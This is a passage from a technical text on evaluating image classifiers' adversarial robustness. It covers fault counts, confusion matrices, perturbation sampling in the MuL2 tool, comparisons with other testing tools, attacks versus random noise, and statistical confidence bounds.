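The tester's search method can also create these patterns. Network B could produce C's figures if the attack tool stops at one fault per input. A search that keeps sampling near a known failure can raise the count without finding failures around any other seed. Even accurate totals can hide a concentration of faults, since B's 300 failures might include 90 around one picture, with the other 210 spread over the remaining 59. Reporting the median and the largest number of failing samples per affected seed would reveal this.

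### Finding concentrations in the matrix

The full matrix contains more information than the number of filled cells. For example, in Downing and Bultan's road-sign test, the network read 390 exclamation-mark samples as "crosswalk", all of which fall in one cell of the matrix. The network had two hidden layers of 5,000 units each and an accuracy of 98.08% over the 58 classes, and MuL2 tested it for two hours at a radius of 5.

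Ordinary accuracy does not reveal this weakness, and the 390 failures add only one to the class-pair coverage. The matrix shows which confusion a developer should investigate first. Downing and Bultan had to leave out most of its 3,364 cells to make it readable, so they printed only the classes that contributed to the fault count or coverage.

We cannot tell from the number 390 how many seed inputs the samples surround. They might all come from one unusual photograph, or they might be spread across every exclamation-mark sign in the test, and the repairs would differ in the same way as for networks A and B.

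Kuriabov, Miller and Li (2026), in *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers*, fill the matrix with inputs instead of samples, which addresses this problem. In their Tolerance-Region Confusion Matrix, the cell for classes $i$ and $j$ is the number of inputs of class $i$ that some permitted change can turn into class $j$:

$$C_{i,j} = \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}_i} \big[\, j \in \mathcal{R}(x) \,\big]$$

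$\mathcal{D}_i$ is the set of inputs whose true class is $i$, and $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is the set of classes that the network assigns somewhere in the region around $x$. Dividing row $i$ by the number of inputs in $\mathcal{D}_i$ gives the share of those inputs affected by each confusion. If 12 of the 25 cars have versions that the network classifies as vans, the cell shows 48%, whether the tester finds one such version of each car or a thousand.

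Adding the off-diagonal cells in a row does not give the overall affected share, because a car that can be misclassified as either a van or a truck counts in both cells. The total may exceed 100%.

Kuriabov and colleagues also use the diagonal to measure robust accuracy, which is questionable. Their region includes the unperturbed input, so by their formula every correctly classified input counts on the diagonal, even if a tiny change would make the network misclassify it. The diagonal total is therefore always at least as high as ordinary accuracy, which is the upper limit for robust accuracy. A tester who uses this matrix should calculate the affected-input share separately.

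Counting failures by predicted class can reveal another kind of concentration. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (2025) examined networks that classify land from images with many bands of light per pixel. The researchers had trained these networks on adversarial examples to make them more robust. On two datasets, errors from several classes were concentrated in a single dominant class. On one of them, the network misclassified a disproportionate amount of bare soil as meadow. Errors on ordinary optical images were spread more evenly.

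Class-pair coverage can make a collapse into one predicted class look like variety. If a digit network reads all nine other digits as ones, it has nine fault types, the same number as a network with nine unrelated confusions. Fault totals by predicted class would distinguish the two networks.

Totals by expected class show which kinds of input are least robust. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) defines a network's worst-class robust error as the largest of these class errors. In network B's matrix, 2% of the samples around cars fail but only 1% of those around trucks, and the overall rate of 1.5% does not show this difference.

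*On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026), which tests networks that label changes between satellite images, warns that a low attack success rate for a class does not establish robustness if the class is rare or the network handles it badly even without an attack. The same caution applies to an empty row in a robustness confusion matrix. If the network recognises only two of the fifty buses in a dataset, the tester has only two seeds for that class, and they are probably the easiest buses.

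### Distance to the nearest failure

Bastani and colleagues paired adversarial frequency with a second number of a different kind. Adversarial severity is the average distance to the nearest failing point, taken only over the inputs that have one within the radius:

$$\mu(f, \epsilon) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[\rho(f, x) \mid \rho(f, x) \leq \epsilon]$$

A smaller $\mu$ is worse, because smaller changes are then enough to cause a failure. The wording is confusing, since a network with "high" severity in their paper has a low $\mu$. They consider frequency usually more important and suggest using severity to separate networks with similar frequencies.

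Suppose five inputs have their nearest failing points at distances of 4, 10, 16, 25 and 40, and the radius is 20. Three of the five fail within the radius, so the frequency is 60%, and the severity, which is the average of those three distances, is 10. If the network is then improved so that the third distance rises from 16 to 30, the frequency falls to 40%. The severity falls from 10 to 7 because the mildest failure is no longer in the average. This looks like a deterioration, although no input has become easier to attack. Severity can therefore mislead as a measure of progress unless it is reported with the frequency.

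*Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models* (Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis, 2020) uses "adversarial severity" to mean the average distance over all inputs, not just the affected ones. This version needs no radius, and for the original five inputs it would be 19 instead of 10. It also avoids the false deterioration, because increasing any distance raises the average. Anyone comparing published severities has to check which average each paper used.

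Bastani and colleagues tested their two measures on a version of LeNet that classified 99.08% of MNIST test images correctly. They used a radius of 20 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. Finding the exact distance to the nearest failing point would have taken too long, so they searched only the region around each image where the network behaves as a linear function, which linear programming can search efficiently. To save more time, they looked only for points that the network would assign to the class with the second-highest score for the original image. Each image took about 1.5 seconds.

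They compared this search with an earlier one by Szegedy and colleagues. They also used each search to improve the network, by adding the failing images that search found to the training data and training for two more rounds.

| Version of LeNet | Frequency, earlier search | Frequency, linear-programming search | Severity, earlier search | Severity, linear-programming search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
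| Original | 1.32% | 7.15% | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Retrained with the earlier search | 0.99% | 6.97% | 10.9 | 12.4 |
| Retrained with the linear-programming search | 1.12% | 5.03% | 12.2 | 11.7 |

The original network's frequency was more than five times as high under the new search, though neither the network nor the radius had changed. A third method, the signed-gradient attack now called FGSM, found a failure near only one of the 10,000 test images, or 0.01%. All three figures are lower bounds, so the largest is the closest to the true frequency.

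Retraining with the earlier search cut the share of affected inputs by a quarter, as measured with that same search. Measured with the linear-programming search, the share barely fell, from 7.15% to 6.97%. Bastani and colleagues concluded that the network had overfitted to the failures found by one algorithm. A fall in the share is more convincing if it also appears with a search not used in training.

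The network retrained with the linear-programming search improved under both searches, and its frequency fell from 7.15% to 5.03% under the stronger one. Its severity fell from 12.4 to 11.7, which is nominally worse. This may be because, as in the five-input example, retraining removed more of the distant failures than the close ones.

The second experiment used a larger network for CIFAR-10, with an accuracy of 91.31%. Its frequency was 61.5% and its severity only 2.82, so most images had a failing point and it was usually very close. Retraining reduced the frequency only slightly, to 59.6%, but raised the severity to 3.88. Severity was the informative measure here, because nearly as many images were affected as before but an attacker would have needed larger changes on average. Accuracy fell slightly, to 90.35%.

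These results are now mainly of historical interest because both networks are small and much stronger attacks exist. The robustness-perturbation curve, which Scionis and colleagues recommend, presents the same information more fully by plotting robust accuracy at every perturbation size. A reader can use the curve to work out the share of correctly classified inputs affected at any size, and its shape shows how close the nearest failures tend to be.

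The curve matters because two networks' curves can cross, so a ranking by the share of inputs affected at one radius may not hold at another reasonable radius. Scionis and colleagues ranked defended networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and then changed the radius from the usual benchmark value. Under L2, 17 networks for CIFAR-10 moved by at least five places in the ranking. Under L-infinity, all ten networks for ImageNet moved by at least two.

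Published results are also hard to compare because papers summarize the curve differently. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) notes that some papers judge attacks by their success rate at a fixed radius and others by the median perturbation size they need. Readers cannot work out one figure from the other alone.

A complete curve still does not replace the fault count, because it uses only the nearest failing point for each input.

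### Harm and likelihood

Neither sense of fault coverage accounts for how much harm an error does. If a network for skin images reads a melanoma as a harmless mole, a patient may go without treatment. The opposite mistake may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Each kind of mistake adds one to the class-pair coverage, and an image affected by either adds the same amount to the affected-input share.

A tester can deal with this by multiplying the failure rate in each cell of the matrix by a weight for its harm and adding up the results. People who know the application would have to set the weights, and the ranking of two networks might depend on the weights chosen. A simpler method is to list the most dangerous confusions before the test and report them separately. Wang and colleagues describe a related idea called targeted robustness, which requires only that a network not assign an input to a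 particular wrong class. They note that this is useful when resources are limited.

The measures also do not account for how likely a perturbation is to occur in use. An input counts as affected whether its failing sample resembles ordinary camera noise or a pattern that no camera would produce. Buzhinsky and colleagues argue that perturbations limited only by a distance such as L2 or L-infinity are unlikely to arise naturally.

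The researchers tested this concern with generative models, which learn to produce realistic images from a short list of numbers. Small changes to those numbers alter the content of an image while keeping it plausible. The researchers trained five classifiers for each of three tasks: recognising digits, predicting gender from faces and telling bedrooms from churches. They then searched for small changes to the numbers that would cause the classifiers to make mistakes.

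Classifiers that resisted the plausible changes tended to have higher accuracy on unaltered images. Resistance to ordinary L2 and L-infinity perturbations was not associated with higher accuracy. The result is far from conclusive, because each task had only five classifiers and the generated images varied in quality. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a network with a low share of affected inputs in an L2 test will also make fewer mistakes when the lighting changes or a face turns to one side.

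Class-pair coverage also works only for networks that output classes. A network that outputs a steering angle has no confusion matrix, so its tester needs another way to group failures. For example, *Fuzzing the brain* (2025), a study of networks that control nerve stimulation, uses coverage measures based on safety violations.

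## Generating the perturbed inputs

A tester can sample the perturbation region at random or use a method that searches for inputs that cause failures. This choice affects the fault count and the fault coverage, so two testers can get very different values for the same network. Downing and Bultan's tool MuL2 samples at random, and even this simple approach involves several decisions that change the result.

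### How MuL2 makes a sample

MuL2 is a black-box tool, meaning that it uses only the network's answers and never its weights. It makes and tests each sample in six steps:

1. Draw a random number for every pixel from a normal distribution centred on zero.
2. If a pixel is already at its limit and the number would push it past, reverse the number's sign. A black pixel can therefore only get lighter.
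3. Multiply all the numbers by the same factor, so that the L2 length of the whole list equals the radius $r$.
4. Add the numbers to the pixels of the seed image.
5. Deal with any pixel that has still passed a limit, either by rejecting the whole sample or by moving the pixel back to the limit.
6. Run the network. If the sample gets a different class from its seed, count it as a failing sample, unless it lies in a contested region, where the regions of two seeds of different classes overlap.

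Suppose a three-pixel seed image has the values (0, 150, 254) and the radius is 7. MuL2 draws the numbers (−0.6, −1.2, 0.4). The first pixel is black and can't go lower, so MuL2 changes the first number to 0.6. The resulting vector has a Euclidean length of 1.4, so MuL2 multiplies it by 5 to get (3, −6, 2), which has a length of 7. Adding this to the seed gives (3, 144, 256). The last pixel is above the maximum of 255, so MuL2 either rejects the sample or changes it to (3, 144, 255).

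The normal distribution in the first step makes every direction away from the seed equally likely. If MuL2 instead drew each number uniformly between −1 and 1, it would favour directions in which many pixels change by a similar amount, and the failure rate would give more weight to the network's behaviour in those directions.

### Sampling only the surface

The third step puts every sample at exactly distance $r$ from its seed (before any adjustment for pixel limits), so MuL2 tests the surface of the ball and skips the interior. Downing and Bultan chose the surface because samples further from the seed are more likely to fail. For images, this skips less than it might seem to. In a ball with $n$ dimensions, the share of the volume that lies further than a distance $s$ from the centre is

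$$1 - \left(\frac{s}{r}\right)^n$$

A 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 dimensions, one for each pixel. In a ball of radius 4 in this space, about 86% of the volume lies more than 3.99 from the center. In three dimensions, the same outer layer would contain less than 1% of the volume.

Drawing evenly from the whole ball therefore produces samples that are nearly all close to the surface, so the results are similar to those from sampling only the surface. In two hours of testing on LeNet1, with clipping at the pixel limits, sampling the whole ball produced 10,665 failing samples and 57 fault types, while sampling the surface produced 10,798 failing samples and 56 fault types. Across three networks and several ways of handling pixel limits, surface sampling had the higher fault count in six of the seven comparisons with any failures. The margin was always below 10%, and Downing and Bultan give only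 one count per setting, so chance may explain some of the difference.

Neither method explores the interior of the ball. If a tester samples uniformly from the whole ball, the chance that a sample lands within 3.5 of the seed is less than 1 in $10^{45}$. Both methods would miss a small pocket of failing images at a distance of 2. Finding the nearest failure requires deliberately searching closer to the seed.

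### Pixel limits

Pixels have a minimum and a maximum value, and an image with a pixel outside those limits cannot exist. Downing and Bultan compared three ways of dealing with this. The first makes no allowance for the limits while generating samples and throws out the impossible images afterwards. The second, which they call "constrained", reverses signs as in step 2 and rejects any sample that still breaks a limit. The third, "constrained adjusted", also reverses signs but moves offending pixels back to the limit, which is usually called clipping. These are the results for LeNet1 after two hours of surface sampling at radius 4 around 1,000 seed inputs:

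| Handling of pixel limits | Samples rejected | Failing samples | Class-pair coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 of 90 |
| Rejection | 98.54% | 4,897 | 20 of 90 |
| Clipping | 0% | 10,798 | 56 of 90 |

The first method fails because MNIST digits have black backgrounds. A sample is valid only if every black pixel gets lighter, and with just 100 black pixels the chance is 1 in $2^{100}$. Downing and Bultan point out that PROVERO, an earlier sampling tool, does not handle limits on pixel values either.

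Reversing the signs solves the problem for pixels exactly at a limit, but not for pixels near a limit. Many pixels in a handwritten stroke are almost white, and a random change pushes each of them past the maximum nearly half the time. For a digit with 20 such pixels, all but about one sample in a million would be discarded.

This probably also explains why rejection reduced coverage so much. The count under rejection was a little under half the count under clipping, but coverage fell from 56 to 20. Digits with few near-white pixels would supply most of the accepted samples, so the test would find many failures around a small number of seeds. On ResNet20 with CIFAR-10 images, rejection removed only 46% of samples, and coverage was 27 with rejection and 29 with clipping.

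The rejection rates also show how easily a reader can misunderstand a radius. At radius 4, a typical pixel in an MNIST image changes by about 4/28, or 0.14. The results make sense only if pixels run from 0 to 1, where 0.14 equals about 36 grey levels. If pixels were whole numbers from 0 to 255, a change of 0.14 would almost never push one past a limit it was not already touching, and MuL2 would have rejected almost nothing. At the CIFAR-10 test's radius of 100, each of an image's 3,072 colour values typically changes by about 1.8, which makes sense only on the 0-to-255 scale. The radius of 4 is therefore the much larger disturbance, and a tester should state the pixel scale next to the radius.

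### What clipping does to the count

Clipping finds the most failures, but it spreads the samples unevenly. If a pixel is two grey levels below white, nearly half of the clipped samples set it to exactly white, which an even draw from the possible images in the region would almost never do. Clipping also pulls samples inside the surface. The example image (3, 144, 255) is only 6.78 from its seed, although the radius was 7.

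Dividing the fault count by the number of samples therefore estimates how often the network fails on the images this generator tends to produce, rather than the share of the region that fails. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) defines probabilistic robustness, the chance that a prediction stays the same under a random perturbation, relative to a chosen distribution of perturbations, so two testers who use the same radius but different distributions are measuring different quantities.

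Rejection keeps the draws evenly spread around each seed, so it is better for estimating the failing share. The tester should then fix the number of accepted samples per seed and average the failure rates over the seeds. Otherwise, seeds whose perturbed inputs rarely break a limit will dominate the total. Collecting enough accepted samples could take impractically long for the near-white digits.

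Clipping also has a practical defence, because a camera sensor that receives too much light records the maximum value, so real noise piles up at the limits too. Downing and Bultan recommend clipping because it finds more faults, though they acknowledge that it makes the samples non-uniform. This is reasonable for finding failures or for running the same test on two networks, as they did with LeNet1 and LeNet5. But a tester who reports the share of samples that fail should say if the samples were clipped.

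### Contested regions

A larger radius causes a different problem. If a picture of a 4 and a picture of a 9 are less than $2r$ apart, their perturbation regions overlap. Robustness around the first picture requires the network to classify an image in the overlap as a 4, while robustness around the second requires a 9, so any answer fails at least one requirement. Downing and Bultan call these overlaps robustness conflict regions and do not count failures inside them. This partly answers the objection that no useful network can be robust everywhere, because the overlaps are some of the places where a border between classes ought to be.

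Before the test begins, MuL2 works out which seeds are neighbours. It can then check each sample against the neighbouring seeds before running the network, or run the network first and check only the failing samples. Downing and Bultan tried both orders in 20-minute runs, with large radii so that more regions would overlap.

| Network and radius | Failures before the check | Discarded as contested | Faults left, check after the network | Faults left, check before the network |
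|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet1, 11 | 15,573 | 279 | 15,294 | 13,666 |
| LeNet5, 11 | 12,098 | 342 | 11,756 | 6,826 |
| ResNet20, 3,500 | 5,158 | 184 | 4,974 | 4,457 |

The second and third columns come from the runs that did the check after the network had classified the samples. For LeNet1, the check removed 279 of 15,573 failures, or 1.8%. Checking afterwards left more faults in all three cases because it saved time. A sample that keeps its seed's class cannot be a failure, so there is no need to measure its distance from every neighbour. On these small networks, measuring the distances can take longer than classifying the sample. The advantage might disappear for a very large network, where classifying each sample takes much longer.

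MuL2 also does better when it ignores overlaps between seeds of the same class. If two pictures of a 4 are close together, an image between them should still be a 4, so any other answer is a legitimate fault.

The small number of discarded failures does not show that the other 98% are real mistakes. A sample on the surface around one seed enters another seed's region only if it has moved more than halfway towards that seed. In 784 dimensions, a sample at distance $r$ in a random direction typically moves only $r/28$ along any particular line, or about 0.4 at radius 11. Pixel limits change this figure somewhat, because they push samples in some directions more than others. Even so, random samples will often miss an overlap that covers much of the distance between two seeds.

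The check also depends on the tester's choice of seeds. It can detect a border between two classes only if seeds from both lie close enough together. Downing and Bultan's ImageNet tests used 2,000 seeds for 1,000 classes, which leaves few chances for a useful overlap.

The check can also discard real faults. If an image lies between a 4 and a 9 and the network classifies it as a 2, the prediction matches neither seed, but MuL2 still discards the failure. A better rule would discard a failure only when the predicted class matches that of a neighbouring seed. People could also label a random sample of the remaining failures to estimate how many images still clearly belong to their original class.

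### DeepConcolic: counting different things

Downing and Bultan compared MuL2 with three tools that look for failures in other ways. One of them, DeepConcolic, uses concolic testing, which combines real inputs with symbolic reasoning about the network. *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes a version based on linear programming. This version starts from an existing input and writes part of the network's calculation as linear equations and inequalities. It then finds the closest new input that meets a chosen condition, such as activating an internal unit that no earlier test has activated. The method needs full access to the network, and it does not work for very large networks or for some common types of unit.

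DeepConcolic and MuL2 each ran for 10 hours on the same MNIST network with the same 100 seeds. Both used a radius of 3, but DeepConcolic measured it in the L-infinity norm and MuL2 in the L2 norm. MuL2 found more faults, even though its region was much smaller.

That result is weaker than it looks because DeepConcolic counts pairs of samples, and neither sample has to be near a seed. Some pairs lie on opposite sides of a border where the class should change. Downing and Bultan say that the two tools' fault coverage can't be compared for this reason, but the same objection applies to the fault counts, which they do compare.

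MuL2 also generates inputs faster than DeepConcolic, because it needs a list of random numbers and one run of the network for each sample, while DeepConcolic has to solve an optimisation problem. In this experiment, DeepConcolic chose its inputs to raise neuron coverage, so failures were a by-product. The faster generator will score higher on faults per hour even if the slower one finds failures that random sampling would never reach.

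### DeepHunter: choosing the radius

DeepHunter uses neuron coverage to guide its search, and its mutations are designed for images. For the comparison on LeNet5, Downing and Bultan used ten seed images from the experiments of DeepHunter's developers and the settings those developers had found best for that network. DeepHunter's fault coverage rose quickly for about five minutes and then levelled off, while MuL2's kept rising.

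MuL2 exceeded DeepHunter's coverage only when its radius rose from 9 to 9.5, and DeepHunter's fault count only when the radius reached 11. A larger region usually contains more failures, and DeepHunter's mutations had no matching increase, so these results do not show that MuL2 searches better.

Downing and Bultan defend the larger radius by printing several failing images from radius 9.5, which they consider still readable. A failure on a readable image is useful to a developer whatever the radius. But a few examples cannot show how many of the other images are readable, and the higher fault count came from an even larger radius. A fairer experiment would fix the permitted changes before the test. The tester could measure how far DeepHunter's images are from their seeds and give MuL2 the same range, or ask people to label images from both tools and count only failures on images they label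 correctly.

A comparison that stopped after five minutes would favour DeepHunter more than a longer one. A flat curve could mean that DeepHunter had found every kind of confusion its mutations can cause, or that its search was stuck. The comparison used only ten images, too few to tell which tool would do better on other images.

MuL2 can test any classifier whose inputs are lists of numbers, whereas DeepHunter's mutations apply only to images.

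### DeepRover: one failure per input

DeepRover is designed to fool a network with as few queries as possible, and it usually stops after one success per seed. Downing and Bultan point out that this gives high fault coverage, since the successes come from many different inputs, but does not show which misclassifications are common.

To get a comparable count, they used a loop that picked one of 2,000 seeds for ResNet50 at random, attacked it, and recorded one failure or none after a set number of attempts. Each tool had two hours and a radius of 4. MuL2 had a higher fault count and higher class-pair coverage at every limit they set on DeepRover's attempts.

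Trying several limits was sensible because no single setting was obviously right. The task still suited MuL2. DeepRover is useful when queries are scarce, for example when a company charges for each one or blocks users who send too many. Measuring by time does not capture that advantage. In the loop, DeepRover also had to start a new attack whenever it returned to a seed it had already used to fool the network.

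Comparing the shares of affected inputs would have suited DeepRover's purpose better, but Downing and Bultan do not report them. MuL2's 1,310 failing samples for ResNet50 came from a test with 2,000 seeds, so even if each failure came from a different seed, 690 seeds had none. An attack tool might have fooled the network on many of those 690, and a fault count would not reveal it.

### Random disturbances and deliberate attacks

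*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) distinguishes testing whether the region contains any failing point (the worst case) from measuring what proportion of the region fails (the average case). An optimised attack is suited to the worst case, and random sampling to the average case.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard attack that uses the network's derivatives to determine whether making each pixel lighter or darker would increase the network's error. It moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the error, brings any pixel that has gone too far back inside the region, and repeats this, often 10 or 20 times. The steps build on one another, whereas most of the changes in a random sample cancel out.

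A simplified network shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the border between two classes is flat near the seed and lies at a distance $d$, and ignore pixel limits. If a sample lies on the surface of an L2 ball of radius $r$ in $n$ dimensions, the chance that it crosses the border is approximately

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{d\sqrt{n}}{r}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a number from the standard normal distribution is below $z$. For a 784-pixel image and a radius of 4, the expression in brackets is $-7d$. If the border is 0.3 from the seed, about 1.8% of random samples fail. At a distance of 0.5, about 1 in 4,300 fail, and at 1, about 1 in 780 billion. An attack that moves straight towards the border succeeds in all three cases and uses at most a quarter of the permitted distance.

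Real borders are curved, so these figures are only a guide, but experiments on real networks show the same gap. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared training methods using 229 networks. For the random test, they drew 100 perturbed versions of each image. For the attacks, they used PGD and others, including AutoAttack. These are their results for three versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 grey levels per pixel:

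| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Random samples that fail | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 2.36% | 0.0% |
| With random noise | 94.17% | 0.88% | 0.0% |
| With PGD attacks | 83.83% | 0.37% | 46.34% |

Training ResNet-18 with random noise removed more than 60% of its failures on random samples but gave no protection against AutoAttack. A tester who relied on the fault count would report a large improvement, although an attacker could still fool the network on every image. The vision transformer ViT-L, a much larger network with a different design, failed on only 0.7% of random samples after standard training, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was also 0.0%.

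The last two columns have different denominators. The random test includes only images that the network classifies correctly before any change, while the attack figure covers all test images. For the PGD-trained network, about 55% of the correctly classified images (46.34 / 83.83) were still classified correctly under attack. The affected-input share was therefore at least 45%, even though fewer than 4 random samples in 1,000 failed.

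Random sampling is a harder test at a larger radius, but it is still weaker than an attack. When Zhang and colleagues allowed changes of about 31 grey levels, the standard network's predictions stayed the same on 47% of random samples, the noise-trained network's on 70% and the PGD-trained network's on 95%. The noise-trained network did far better than the standard one on this test, but both failed completely under an attack with about a quarter of that range.

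PRBench concludes that training against attacks usually improves resistance to random disturbances as well, but that the reverse is not true. The results in the table fit this, but the PGD-trained network's gain came with a loss of 11 percentage points in ordinary accuracy.

However, resistance to attacks does not always predict resistance to random perturbations. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) developed a training method that gives less weight to the most extreme attack images. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, their network kept its answer on 80.62% of large random perturbations, compared with 77.03% for a PGD-trained network. Under a PGD attack, their network's accuracy was 32.53% and the PGD-trained network's was 45.80%. The ranking reversed in the same way in all four combinations of dataset and network that they tested. Choosing between these networks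 therefore requires deciding whether attacks or random perturbations matter more.

The choice between typical and worst-case perturbations depends on where the network will be used. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues for robustness to most perturbations instead of all of them, partly because training for the worst case can be too conservative. This makes sense for a camera on a factory line, where disturbances come from dust and poor lighting, but less so for a spam filter or a face-recognition lock, since people will search for the rare input that gets through.

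A failed attack does not prove the region is safe either. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) notes that it shows only that nobody has found a failing point yet. A stronger attack may find one, as Bastani and colleagues' search did. A tester who expects attackers should therefore try several strong attacks and name them in the report.

If both attacks and random disturbances are a concern, the tester can attack each seed to estimate the affected-input share and draw separate random samples to estimate the failure rate. The tester should keep the two sets of failing samples separate. If an attack adds 500 failures to the 300 that random sampling found in 15,000 draws, the total of 800 does not measure how often random disturbances cause a mistake.

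## Deciding how many samples are enough

As a test runs longer, the fault count, the affected-input share and the class-pair coverage can only rise or stay level, because the failing samples, affected seeds and fault types already found still count. These measures therefore mean little without the number of samples. The failure rate, which is the share of samples that fail, fluctuates at first and then settles near a fixed value.

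Suppose a tester has 1,000 seed inputs. Around 50 of them, 10% of the perturbation region fails. Around another 100 the figure is 1%, around another 200 it is 0.1%, and the remaining 650 regions contain no failures. On average, the tester would get these results:

| Samples per seed | Fault count | Affected-input share | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62 | 4.4% | 0.62% |
| 100 | 620 | 13.2% | 0.62% |
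| 1,000 | 6,200 | 27.6% | 0.62% |
| 10,000 | 62,000 | 35.0% | 0.62% |

The network is the same in every row, but a reader who saw 4.4% in one paper and 35% in another would probably assume the second network was much worse. The share can't exceed 35% because only 350 regions contain failures, but in a real test nobody knows that limit.

A tester should plot each measure against the number of samples, preferably on a logarithmic scale. Sampling should proceed in rounds, with one sample around every seed per round. If the tester finishes one seed before starting the next, the plot mostly reflects the order of the seeds. The horizontal axis should show samples rather than hours, because a time limit gives a slower network fewer samples.

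If the fault count or fault coverage is still rising when the test ends, its last value is only a lower bound. A plateau is harder to interpret because the search may be stuck, as DeepHunter's may have been when its coverage levelled off.

### A margin of error for the failure rate

If $k$ of $n$ independent samples fail, the estimated failure rate is $\hat{p} = k/n$, and an approximate 95% confidence interval is

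$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

If many testers repeated the test and each calculated a 95% confidence interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true failure rate. For 300 failures in 15,000 samples, the interval runs from 1.8% to 2.2%. Halving its width takes four times as many samples.

The formula works badly when there are few failures. With three failures in 1,500 samples, its lower limit is below zero. The exact binomial interval, which most statistics software can calculate, runs from about 0.04% to 0.58%.

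When no sample fails, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the tester had proved that the region was safe. A better approach is to ask how high the failure rate could be without making this result very unlikely. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ samples is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives a 95% upper bound of

$$p \leq 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

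After 300 samples without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. After 15,000, the bound is 0.02%.

Even with a bound of 0.02%, the number of failing images in the 28-by-28-pixel region described earlier could have 813 digits. Downing and Bultan suggest combining sampling with exact reasoning about the network's arithmetic. Sampling would quickly handle regions where many images fail, and the exact method would distinguish regions with no failures from those with a few. Exact counting is still impractical for large networks.

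### Testing a threshold with PROVERO

Sometimes a tester needs to know only whether the failure rate is below a limit. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, present a tool called PROVERO for this purpose. The user chooses a threshold $\theta$, a margin $\eta$ and an error probability $\delta$. If $p$ is the true failing share of the region, PROVERO guarantees that

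- if $p \leq \theta$, it answers "yes" with probability at least $1-\delta$;
- if $p > \theta + \eta$, it answers "no" with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The guarantee does not cover values of $p$ between $\theta$ and $\theta+\eta$, so a "yes" is strong evidence only that the failing share is no greater than $\theta+\eta$. In one experiment, Baluta and colleagues used a threshold of 0.0001 and a margin of 0.001, so a "yes" was strong evidence only that the share was no greater than 0.0011, eleven times the threshold.

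The obvious way to get such a guarantee is to estimate $p$ to within half the margin. With a threshold of 0.1, a margin of 0.001 and an error probability of 1%, the standard formula requires over 55 million samples. PROVERO saves samples by running easier tests first. In the paper's illustration, the true share $p$ is 0.3. PROVERO first tests whether the share is below 0.03 or above 0.06, and the result does not allow a "yes". It then tests whether the share is below 0.15 or above 0.25 and gets "above 0.25". This is also above the threshold of 0.1, so PROVERO can answer "no". Baluta and colleagues calculate that their method needs 4,246 samples when the true share is 0.3.

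If the easy tests are inconclusive, PROVERO halves the intervals and tests closer to the threshold. It needs very many samples only when the true share is close to the threshold.

Baluta and colleagues tested PROVERO on 38 networks for MNIST and ImageNet, with about 3,000 to 50 million hidden units. PROVERO had up to 600 seconds per image for the MNIST networks and 2,000 seconds for the ImageNet networks. It reached no decision in fewer than 5% of the MNIST cases and 2% of the ImageNet cases. ERAN, a verifier that tries to prove that no failures exist, ran out of time on all the ImageNet networks. PROVERO's answers are weaker than a proof, but they still took an average of about 80,000 samples per image on the MNIST networks at the 0.0001 threshold, and between 640,000 and 750,000 on three ImageNet networks.

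The researchers also used PROVERO to find the largest radius at which the failing share stayed below about 0.1%. They compared this radius with the smallest change that a PGD attack needed to fool the network on the same image. The average correlation across the networks was 0.86, so images that resisted random samples also tended to resist the attack. The researchers suggest that this radius could help compare the robustness of two networks. However, they calculated each correlation from 25 images tested on a single network, so the correlations don't show whether the radius can identify the network that is harder to attack. The noise-trained ResNet-18 in the previous section had an advantage on random samples that disappeared under attack, so a network with a larger radius may not be harder to attack.

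### Why samples around one seed are not independent evidence

PROVERO's guarantee applies to one region at a time. A tester who wants to know how a network will behave on new inputs has to combine results from many seeds. Samples around the same seed tend to succeed or fail together, so a binomial interval, which requires independent samples, can be far too narrow.

Suppose a tester draws 100 samples around each of 1,000 seeds, and 2,000 of the 100,000 samples fail. The failure rate is 2%. How certain that figure is depends on where the failures are:

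| Where the failures are | Interval if every sample counts as independent | Interval from resampling seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Every region fails at a rate of 2% | 1.9% to 2.1% | 1.9% to 2.1% |
| 40 seeds have 50 failures each, and the rest have none | 1.9% to 2.1% | 1.4% to 2.6% |

In the second case, a different random choice of 1,000 seeds might easily have included 30 or 50 vulnerable ones instead of 40. The 100,000 samples give about as much information about the network's overall failure rate as 2,000 samples around 2,000 different seeds.

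The last column comes from a cluster bootstrap. "Cluster" here means all the samples around one seed, not a fault cluster. The procedure has four steps:

1. Record the number of samples and failures for each seed.
2. Draw 1,000 seeds at random from the original 1,000, putting each one back after drawing it. Some seeds will appear several times and others not at all. Each seed brings all 100 of its samples.
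3. Calculate the failure rate for this new set.
4. Repeat the second and third steps several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

In the second case, doubling the samples to 200 per seed would barely narrow the interval, because the uncertainty comes from the choice of seeds. Using 2,000 seeds with 100 samples each would narrow it to about 1.6% to 2.4%. If the tester cares only about these 1,000 inputs, the choice of seeds adds no uncertainty and the narrow interval is adequate.

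Resampling can't correct a bad choice of seeds, so the tester should select them at random from the kind of input the network will receive. If several seeds are near-copies, such as neighbouring frames of a video, the tester should resample them as a group.

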